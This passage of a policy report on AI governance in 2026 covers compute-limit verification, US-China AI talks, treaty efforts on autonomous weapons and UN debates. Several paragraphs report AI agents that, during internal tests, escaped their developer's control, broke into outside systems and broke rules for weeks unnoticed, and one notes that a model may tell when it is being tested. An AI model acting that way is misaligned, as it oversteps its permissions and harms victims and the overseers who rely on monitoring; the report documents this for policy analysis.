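| 1 year | 7,900 | 11 megawatts |
| 8 years | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts |

The chips for the 100-day run would fill about 3,600 servers, which fit in a hall smaller than a football pitch. The power supply is harder to hide. The site would need 41 megawatts, roughly what 34,000 American homes use, so it would have a substation and a lot of cooling equipment outside, and satellites can photograph both. Analysts would probably find the building, but they would also find many ordinary data centres of that size, and they couldn't tell from a photograph which one was breaking the agreement. The government could also try to disguise the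 site's power use by putting it next to an aluminium smelter, which can use more than ten times as much.

The one-year run is more worrying because it needs only eleven megawatts, which an ordinary factory could use. The government could also spread the chips over several sites, although this would slow the training and create heavy network traffic between them. In either case, it would have to get the chips secretly. The middle estimate for chip smuggling in 2024 was nearly five times what the 100-day run needs.

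The threshold also becomes less effective over time. If algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, then in two years a 100-day run could train an equally capable model with about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold. Each time, the agreement would cover more companies and universities, and the sites would be harder to find.

Compute limits on frontier AI look verifiable for a few years at a time. They probably would not stop a determined government permanently, but they could delay it and force it to run a real risk of being caught.

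### Where the United States and China stand

By early December 2026, the two countries had agreed to something much more like the hotline than the inspections. At a summit in Beijing in May, they decided to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials argued such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can presumably see that too, which gives it a reason to be guarded.

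The US and China held the first session of their AI dialogue in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi urged safeguards at the White House, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

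During the visit, the two governments established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The agreements included no limits on AI and no inspections. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

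The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), while the Chinese text kept "AI". The difference is harmless in a press release, but negotiators drafting an agreement with obligations would have to settle whether the two terms cover the same systems.

The incident channel could be useful. OpenAI has said that during an internal exercise in June, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, officials there might mistake it for an American attack, and a quick message through the channel could prevent retaliation. But the US government can only send that message if it knows what happened, and OpenAI's agents had been breaking rules for weeks before the company understood what they were doing.

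By 17 November, public statements still had not specified who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The 1963 hotline was working ten weeks after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the agreement.

China's record is another reason for doubt. War on the Rocks notes that Washington and Beijing already have several crisis links, but Beijing rarely uses them in a crisis. In February 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal by logogram, would have the two sides exchange routine technical messages between emergencies. That seems sensible, because officials who write to each other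 regularly are more likely to answer in an emergency. But the channel would be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments, so it would not verify compliance.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China would also share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a first step towards shared evaluations, but it falls far short of examining each other's models.

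Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulations meant to suppress the technology. Xi called for more coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

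Bessent announced something more specific the next day, but his wording changed during the interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version would exclude many smaller attacks. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes only Xi's general statement about human control. Either version would be hard to verify, because an inspector can't tell from looking at a weapon whether a person will approve its next strike.

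Three days before the meeting, Washington had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new curbs as a test of the détente. The curbs also make verification harder. An honest Chinese entry in a chip registry would show Washington which smuggled chips had arrived and help it close the smuggling routes, so Beijing has a strong reason to withhold that information while the curbs last.

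The two presidents were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne listed tariff cuts and the trade truce as the unfinished business for that meeting.

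## Can killer robots be banned by treaty?

Autonomous weapons are the only part of AI for which Guterres has asked for a treaty year after year. Around 100 governments want binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel do not, and any one of them can block a deal in the forum where states discuss these weapons. A treaty is still possible, but it would probably either be weak or lack some of the most important military powers.

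On 22 September Guterres said, "Killer robots must have no place in our future." The passages that Moyo and ABC News reported do not include a call for a treaty, but no account printed the whole speech, so he may have made one. He had been blunter in July, when he said in Geneva that machines that choose a target and kill without human control "must be banned by international law", according to the news site Common Dreams. He asked for treaty negotiations at a UN arms conference on 16 November and at the Security Council on 24 November.

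### What counts as a killer robot?

Killer robots are formally called lethal autonomous weapons systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, defines them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) adds that users probably will not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

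This definition covers a drone that searches a village for people carrying rifles and attacks those it finds. Ukraine reportedly killed Russian soldiers with AI-powered drones as early as 2024, according to Semafor, which describes such weapons as fully autonomous. The definition excludes Israel's Habsora software, which picks out targets for air strikes far faster than analysts can, because officers still order the attacks.

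A human can approve a strike without really deciding on it, so the line is less clear than these examples suggest. The American system Maven reportedly helped commanders select 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. Working without a break, one officer checking all of them would have had 86 seconds for each, and ten officers dividing the work would have had about 14 minutes. Campaigners therefore ask for "meaningful human control", but states have not agreed on how to write that into law, as UN News' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* reported in 2025.

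Some older weapons that few people want to ban also count as autonomous under the ICRC's definition. One is the Phalanx, a gun that American warships have carried since about 1980. It can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself because a sailor would be too slow. Governments that own such systems prefer narrower definitions. China's 2018 definition covered only weapons that learn as they operate and that nobody can switch off once they have started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban on those terms would require China to give up very little.

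In early September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story. This is progress after many years, but countries that accept the definition may still disagree on whether to ban the weapons.

### Are armies already using them?

Killer robots are already in use, but sources disagree about how widely. In July, UN News wrote that they were "already the norm" on the battlefield. In November, the AP reported activists as saying that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few places but were not yet widespread. The AP's account is more credible because the activists said this despite having good reason to say that the weapons are everywhere.

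NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes the drones in today's wars as semi-autonomous, with humans controlling them remotely, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave nearly all of them legal. Drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, according to UN figures in the same report. Deliberate attacks on civilians are already war crimes, so these deaths are a better argument for enforcing existing law than for writing new law.

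Armies are adding autonomy to drones mainly because of jamming. A pilot steers an ordinary attack drone by radio, and the enemy can jam that link in the last few hundred metres. A drone with software that recognises a tank can finish the attack alone. A human has still chosen the target, but the drone's makers need only change some of the code to let it look for tanks by itself.

### Thirteen years of talks

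States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Each of its protocols covers one kind of weapon, and a state can join some and not others. The best precedent is the 1995 protocol that banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new protocol.

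Campaign groups launched the international alliance Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began discussing the subject the next year. Guterres first called for a ban in 2018. In July 2023 he proposed a legally binding instrument by 2026 that would prohibit weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate the rest. "Ban" is therefore a slightly misleading word, since many autonomous weapons would remain legal under conditions. In October 2023 he and the president of the ICRC jointly appealed for new rules by 2026, as Atlas of Wars reported.

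The General Assembly has backed the effort by large margins every year since 2023. Its First Committee, where all member states vote on disarmament, passed the first resolution that year by 164 votes to 5. The vote was 161 to 3 in 2024, with 13 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*), and 156 to 5 in 2025, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). In 2026 the number in favour rose to 163 (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

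When the full Assembly confirmed the committee's decisions, the votes in favour rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024, according to a forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The rise mostly reflects which delegations were present, since 164 states had already voted yes in committee in 2023. A more important change came in 2025, when the United States voted against the third resolution after supporting the first two.

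The resolutions are also weaker than what Guterres is asking for. In the 2025 text, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025), states call on the CCW parties to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The text sets no date for those negotiations and does not require the instrument to be binding, so a government can vote for it and still oppose a treaty.

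An expert group did the drafting in Geneva. Its mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument, by consensus and "without prejudging its nature", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that the number of states that wanted to move on to negotiations rose from over 40 to over 70 during the March session, partly because a group of African states joined. The expert group's chair later told a United Nations meeting that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

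Pressure on governments grew in the weeks before the November conference. The ICRC wanted states to draft binding rules within a year, and Pope Leo XIV supported the proposal. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quoted the warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots asked the conference to mandate negotiations on a legal instrument.

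### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The CCW parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for a review conference, held about every five years. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed opening negotiations. On the first day, Russia held up the meeting by objecting to its agenda. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, said the dispute was over the European Union's right to speak, and that the parties never formally adopted an agenda and had to work informally all week (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The United States then proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

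At about 4:30 on Saturday morning, the diplomats announced a compromise. According to Rauf, states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. The compromise leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Rauf said Russia had insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions". Guterres had asked for both in his message to the conference five days earlier.

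The choice of "elaborate" over "negotiate", which Rauf emphasizes, may not matter much by itself. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the committee's work had produced a treaty. But states had said from the start that they wanted a convention. In Geneva they specified only "an instrument", which could be a protocol, a political declaration or a list of good practices.

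Deen's headline overstates the case by calling this a dead end. The old mandate covered only the elements of an instrument, while under the new one states are supposed to write the instrument itself. The two-year term is also much closer to what the treaty's supporters wanted than to the five years the United States wanted. An unnamed diplomat told AFP that a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate", as quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Still, every government that objected in 2026 can object again in 2028, and the decision gives none of them a reason to change position.

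States have missed Guterres's 2026 deadline for a treaty on killer robots and have not begun negotiating one. In May 2025 he called for the "conclusion of a legally binding instrument by 2026", according to the United Nations' *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*. The AP story, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), describes a less ambitious deadline, for launching negotiations by 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement to hold more talks a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty.

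Even if the next two years go well, binding rules are still years away. The protocol on blinding lasers took 33 months to come into force after states adopted it. If states adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons at the end of 2028 and ratify it at the same pace, it will come into force in the second half of 2031 and bind only the states that have joined it.

The three-year deadline gave willing states plenty of time to negotiate a treaty. States negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines in about 14 months and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions in about 15, but both times they negotiated outside the CCW and went ahead without the countries that objected. The deadline left far too little time for a treaty that needed Russia's consent.

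### The arguments for a ban

Suppose an autonomous drone mistakes a minibus for a troop carrier and kills a family. The commander followed the manual, the programmer wrote the code three years earlier, and the manufacturer met the army's specifications. A court would struggle to convict any of them, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that the commander remains accountable and that "you cannot hold a machine accountable". Defenders of these weapons can accept both statements, but it seems unfair to punish a commander for a strike that nobody could have predicted. A treaty could address this by forbidding commanders to launch weapons whose behaviour they cannot predict.

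The laws of war are hard to turn into software. An attacker has to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software may soon be better than people at recognising a tank, but it is much harder to recognise that a man with a rifle is a farmer guarding his goats, or that a wounded soldier is trying to surrender. The military advantage of a strike also depends on the commander's plans, which the drone's software may have no data on. This argument is strong for weapons that target people in towns but weak for a gun that shoots down missiles at sea, so it supports Guterres's two tiers better than a total ban.

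Autonomous weapons could also start or widen a war. If two countries station them along a disputed border, one false detection could set off an exchange of fire before any officer understands what is happening. The General Assembly has listed miscalculation, escalation and an arms race among its concerns. There is little direct evidence of these risks yet, because two such forces have never faced each other in a crisis. Leaders may also be more willing to attack if they are risking machines rather than their own soldiers.

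Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, worries that criminals and armed groups will get these weapons. She told NPR that some, unlike nuclear weapons, are easy to buy or even build. She is right, but this is an awkward argument for a treaty, because treaties bind governments, not criminals who build weapons from shop-bought drones and free software. A treaty could still help by stopping governments from supplying such groups and by keeping the best models off the export market.

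### The arguments against one

Some people think autonomous weapons would save civilian lives. Semafor mentions a roboticist who argues that they would be better than frightened soldiers at distinguishing combatants from civilians. A robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself, and it will not take revenge for a dead friend. Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the arms company Anduril, has said the choice is between "smart weapons and dumb weapons", according to Common Dreams. Even the General Assembly accepts in its resolution that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances.

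Even if this is true of each strike, it could be false of the war as a whole. If a more accurate weapon halves the civilian deaths per strike but an army then strikes three times as often, total deaths rise by half. An Israeli intelligence source said that Habsora had created a "mass assassination factory" in which quantity mattered more than quality. Habsora only picks targets, and one source is weak evidence, but the account illustrates how speed can cancel out precision. Luckey also presents a false choice, because a two-tier treaty would let armies keep many smart weapons as long as a person controlled them.

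Autonomous weapons would also keep soldiers out of danger, and a philosopher cited by Semafor argued in 2022 that robots would spare young people the "moral burden" of war. These are serious benefits, especially for a smaller country defending itself against a larger one. But ordinary drone operators are already kilometres from their targets, so autonomy adds less safety than it first appears. And governments may find it easier to order killing if nobody carries the moral burden of it.

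The objection that a ban would be unenforceable is harder to answer. The difference between a legal and an illegal drone may be a few lines of code, which inspectors could not see from outside and an army could change overnight. The ban on blinding lasers has held up well without inspections, but armies had little use for those lasers, whereas a drone that jamming cannot stop can decide a battle. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian invasion. An unverified ban would probably hold for weapons that armies can do without, such as drones that hunt individuals by their faces, but fail for those they badly want.

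The United States and Russia have long argued that existing law is enough. The laws of war apply to every weapon, and the General Assembly agrees that this includes autonomous ones. Many states must also check whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it. But each government does this itself, usually in secret, and existing law does not specify how much control a human must keep. One army may think 86 seconds per target is fine while another requires an hour. States decided that chemical weapons needed their own treaty even though the customs of war already prohibited poisoning and asphyxiating enemy soldiers.

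These arguments support strict limits better than a complete ban. For example, states could prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. They could still allow an anti-tank drone to search on its own, but only for half an hour and within a few square kilometres where its operator has reason to believe there are no civilians. An army would give up fairly little by accepting such rules. States could still cheat, but after a suspicious attack investigators could at least ask who had set the weapon's limits and what they were.

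### A treaty without the military powers

Governments that want a treaty can pursue one outside the CCW. Rauf, speaking personally, said the most committed states were increasingly prepared to do so if the CCW stays blocked. They could hold their own conference, as they did for mines and cluster munitions, or use the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, but the Assembly adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3.

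Such a treaty would have stronger terms but would leave out the countries that most need to be in it. The campaign funder Lex International names the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations. These four would go on developing the weapons, and their neighbours might refuse to give up theirs. But some countries join treaties late, as China did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020. A treaty can also influence countries that never join, because companies that make the banned weapon lose customers and allies that have outlawed it object to fighting alongside it.

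Leaving Geneva too early would give Russia and the United States an excuse to stop talking. It is probably sensible to use the two years while preparing the alternative. The threat of a treaty written without the opponents may be supporters' best way to get concessions from them.

### Should AI have any role in nuclear decisions?

Guterres's demand on nuclear weapons is stricter than his demand on drones and allows no second tier. In September 2025 he told the Security Council that any decision to use them "must rest with humans – not machines", according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). On 24 November 2026 he went further, calling the possible integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications "a recipe for catastrophe", Xinhua reported.

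Almost nobody openly defends letting a machine launch a nuclear missile. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision. Yet a year later, a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command got only 115 votes in the First Committee, with 8 against and 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A broader resolution on military AI passed the same day by 166 to 5. Many governments evidently see nuclear command as a matter for the nuclear powers and their allies.

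Keeping a human in charge of the launch does not remove the danger, because AI could mislead that person. In 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. If software had combined the satellite data with other signals and put the probability of an attack at 99%, he might well have reported one.

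Even an accurate system can produce false alarms. If it checks for missiles once a minute and is wrong only once in a million checks, it will raise a false alarm about every two years. A president would have perhaps ten minutes to decide whether an alarm was real and respond.

A useful agreement would therefore have to cover warning systems as well as launch decisions. The nuclear powers could require, for instance, that a separate sensor running different software confirm any warning before it reaches a president. They would be reluctant to discuss the details, since a rival who knows how a warning system works can deceive it more easily. But each could adopt and announce the rule on its own, without a treaty.

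## How did governments respond that week?

Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the general debate, according to the Center on International Cooperation. That figure does not measure support for Guterres, because it counts any mention of AI, even in a speech rejecting regulation, and so presumably includes Donald Trump's. The leaders quoted by news agencies mostly shared Guterres's worry or wanted more of the technology for their own countries. None of them endorsed his AI Risk Management Framework by name.

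On 16 September, before his address, Guterres told reporters that stronger AI oversight would be a major focus of his talks with visiting leaders (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down*).

### Trump's reply

Trump refused outright, saying about half an hour into his speech on 22 September that his country "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. The longest version of the passage is in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Stan (2026) could not find an official White House transcript that day and noted in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* that outlets' versions differ in places but agree on the message.

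Trump then said that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and that US documents "and hopefully the world's" would call it "super intelligence". Days earlier he had asked his social media followers to choose between three other names, "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence, according to Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far better than people at almost every mental task, but Trump applied the term to all AI, including existing tools such as spam filters. "Let's see if I have any power," he said of the name's chances. Borenstein (2026) reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that the leaders who spoke after him continued to say "artificial intelligence".

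Trump had been dismissing warnings about AI for more than a week. On 14 September he called himself "the Hoax Buster" on Truth Social and said the hoax was that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World", according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026) reported that he also attacked Amodei for wanting to slow AI down. At the UN he was a little milder and conceded that every major new technology "brings challenges". But he said the people warning about AI were the same ones who had said global warming would kill everyone in 12 years.

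Borenstein traced the 12-year claim to a 2018 UN report, in which scientists estimated how soon the world might pass 1.5°C of warming and did not say that everyone would die. Trump also said the planet had been cooling, but it had warmed by 0.45°C over the past 12 years. His comparison is just as weak because Altman and Amodei, who are giving the AI warnings, are not climate campaigners and run two of the companies whose growth he was promising not to "stifle". Experts have often predicted disasters that never came, and Trump would have had a better argument if he had said so, but that is a reason to examine the evidence for the AI warnings.

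His main reason for refusing was the race with China. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said, and he claimed that the United States was leading "by a lot". The US lead in computing power was large, but the best Chinese models were only months behind, a thin margin if the race is as decisive as he said. His argument also depends on the winner being able to control what it has built, which Guterres doubted.

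Trump said his government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, and that the department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to". Moments later he said of AI, "We're gonna encourage it, not rein it in." The two statements are consistent if he meant that companies may build what they like until they break the law.

The weakness of this approach is that prosecutors normally act only after the damage is done, and they need someone to charge. US hacking law generally requires intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended its agents to break into Hugging Face that summer. Trump said the department had already used its powers on AI "very powerfully", but he did not name the case.

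Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, thought neither speech was useful. He told Borenstein that one made AI sound like science fiction and the other made it "a nonissue". He wanted a debate about which mechanisms give people control over powerful systems. This is a fair complaint about the headlines but harsh on Guterres, who spent one line on killer robots and much more on testing, safety information and oversight.

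### Global rules, national freedom or a share in the technology

The leaders who wanted global rules differed on what to regulate. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was mainly concerned with large technology companies. He accused a handful of them of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" while bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). He said failing to regulate them and AI would be "an unforgivable historical omission".

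Lula had experience of trying to regulate foreign companies alone. In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X for more than five weeks, until the company obeyed the court's orders. The following year Trump cited Brazilian court orders against American social media companies as one of his reasons for a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods. Brazil has more than 200 million people and could withstand the tariff. A smaller country might well back down, so countries that want to regulate these companies have a practical reason to act together.

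The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told business leaders at an event on the sidelines of the general debate that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" to reduce AI's risks while bringing out its potential.

French President Emmanuel Macron wanted both to regulate AI and to compete in developing it. He said every region should develop its own computing power, language models and AI industry, and that France intended to compete at the frontier. He also wanted governments to be able to audit AI models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". Xinhua reported that he asked for more international cooperation in especially sensitive areas such as space, defence and cybersecurity.

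Macron's two aims support each other up to a point. A country that has trained a large model has engineers who know what to look for in someone else's. But more competitors would make it harder to agree on any limit to the pace of development. Two countries that want to slow down together need to watch only each other. If six regions each had a frontier developer, there would be 15 pairs of rivals, and suspicion between just one pair could be enough to restart the race.

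South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was more worried about who would benefit from AI. He said it could drive a new prosperity but would deepen inequality "unless we are properly prepared for it". He proposed a global AI hub in which South Korea would bring together international organisations, development banks, companies and universities to apply AI to problems such as climate change, health and food security. Unlike the Global Fund that Guterres had proposed, the hub can start without a vote in the Assembly, but South Korea will have more say than anyone else over what it does.

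Equitable access was a common theme in the debate. India, whose prime minister stayed away that week, had made wider access to AI resources a theme of the summit it hosted in New Delhi in February. A government still trying to catch up can support Guterres's fund enthusiastically but be wary of his request for pacing, because if AI slows down before that government has any, the countries that already have it will stay ahead.

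The United States wanted national freedom above all. China wanted some of all three, as its ambassador made clear in the Security Council the next day.

### Why the Security Council met on 23 September

France used its September presidency of the Security Council to convene a high-level meeting on AI and international security, which its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to an analysis by the research organisation Security Council Report that Stanciuc cited.

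The Council had discussed AI more generally several times before. At its first such meeting, in 2023, China warned against letting AI become a "runaway horse", and the United States was concerned about its use for censorship and repression, according to Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*. Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, chaired another meeting in 2024. The Council also held an informal dialogue on AI on 2 September 2026, three weeks before the French meeting, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*.

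A European diplomat told Reuters that the main purpose was to draw attention to the practical risks that losing control of AI poses to international security. The diplomat said the key question was whether "algorithms interacting with each other" could one day trigger a war.

Something similar has already happened in finance. In May 2010, automated trading programs reacting to one another helped send American share prices plunging, though prices recovered most of the loss within the hour. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the trades, but no one can reverse an air strike. The comparison is imperfect because trading firms let software buy and sell all day, while armed forces do not normally let it start an attack on another country. Still, the crash shows that programs can each follow their instructions and together produce a result nobody wanted.

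### What the four speakers asked for

The Council heard from Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel, and from the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

Yoshua Bengio warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He said of the agents that had escaped that summer, "They took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human." This describes the gap in Trump's plan, since the Department of Justice cannot charge an agent with a crime.

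Bengio also called for governments to license frontier AI, Stanciuc reported. Under licensing, a company has to show in advance that its system is safe enough, and the government does not have to prove that it is dangerous. A licence required only for release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents escaped during OpenAI's internal tests. A licence to train or test such a model would have covered that case, but regulators would then be judging a system that did not yet exist, or that nobody had examined.

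The Scientific Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, so Bengio was presumably giving his own opinion, although ambassadors could easily have taken it for the Panel's.

Sam Altman said companies should not build AI systems unless they can provide strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe, according to Xinhua. He asked for common international standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

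He did not say how strong the evidence must be, and strong evidence is hard to get through testing. If a model completes 1,000 varied tasks without misbehaving, a standard statistical rule lets testers be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 3 tasks in 1,000. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it could still misbehave up to 3,000 times daily. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million clean runs, and the result would mean little if the model could tell that it was being tested.

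Bengio had told the same meeting that the companies "offer no convincing technical solutions" to the risks they admit. If he is right, Altman's rule would already forbid OpenAI from building its next frontier model. Altman evidently thinks the evidence is better than that, so applying his rule as he stated it would require someone to decide which of them is right.

**Dario Amodei** began with the benefits of AI. He described a molecular machine whose discovery Anthropic had announced, and said it might be a new way to edit genes. He then warned that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Besides a narrow agreement on biological weapons, he wanted a system for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. He also wanted common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a way to notify other countries of AI incidents that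 matter for global security.

**Clément Delangue**, the head of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked, spoke by video and made a more concrete proposal than the other speakers. He suggested that governments require companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent was told, what it did and what happened next. With a trace, the victim of an attack can see how the intruder got in, and other companies can check their own systems for the same weakness.

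A full trace can also contain passwords, customers' data and working instructions for the attack. Companies would need to remove some of this before publishing, and a company that wanted to hide its mistakes could remove too much. Companies could give the full trace to the victim and a government agency, and publish a shorter version.

Delangue disagreed with the others about the main danger. He said it was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning that attackers could have better systems than defenders, and a few companies or countries could have better systems than everyone else. His remedy was more open-source AI. This was in Hugging Face's interest, since its business is hosting open models, but the argument has some force because defenders cannot inspect or adapt a model that its developer keeps private. Attackers can use open models too, so whether openness helps on balance probably depends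 on how quickly defenders can use what they learn.

He also objected to science-fiction imagery and to describing AI as if it were a person, arguing that frightening stories should not drive decisions. But Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared the current state of AI to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

### How Council members replied

British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said the executives were telling governments that "it cannot be left to them" to prevent a disaster, and added, "We cannot ignore them because they are right," according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

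Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global governance structure. He had told the Council much the same a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, so the summer's incidents had not changed the American position at the UN.

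Kratsios said the United States wanted its allies and partners to benefit from AI too. Since 2025 the US government has been promoting exports of American AI as a package of chips, models and software, so in practice partners would benefit largely as customers. That may suit a government that wants a good system quickly and already trusts Washington, but it would give that government no say in how American companies develop their next models.

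The narrowest of Amodei's proposals, an agreement not to use AI to make biological weapons, may still be possible. In his 2025 address to the Assembly, Trump himself promised an AI system to help verify the ban on such weapons, and said he hoped the UN would play a constructive part. The agreement would need no new global institution. It would also be hard to call it a globalist scheme, because the United States has belonged to the treaty banning these weapons since 1975.

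Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, said every country should be free to choose its AI technology. He warned against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" and against unnamed powers that sought "digital hegemony", a clear reference to the United States. He urged countries to promote open-source models, which is China's approach. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarized the Chinese position as a call for shared global governance.

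Shared governance and free choice of technology are compatible as long as the rules are loose, but they begin to conflict if the rules have to stop something. Suppose countries agree that nobody should release a model that can break into a hospital's network, and a Chinese company then publishes one for anyone to download. Other governments could not recall it. China would have to stop the company beforehand, and its ambassador gave no sign in the speech of whether it would.

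The Chinese and American speeches were alike in three ways, despite the dispute between the two countries. Each government offered the rest of the world its own technology and presented the other as the threat to everyone's freedom. Neither offered to let outsiders examine its most advanced models.

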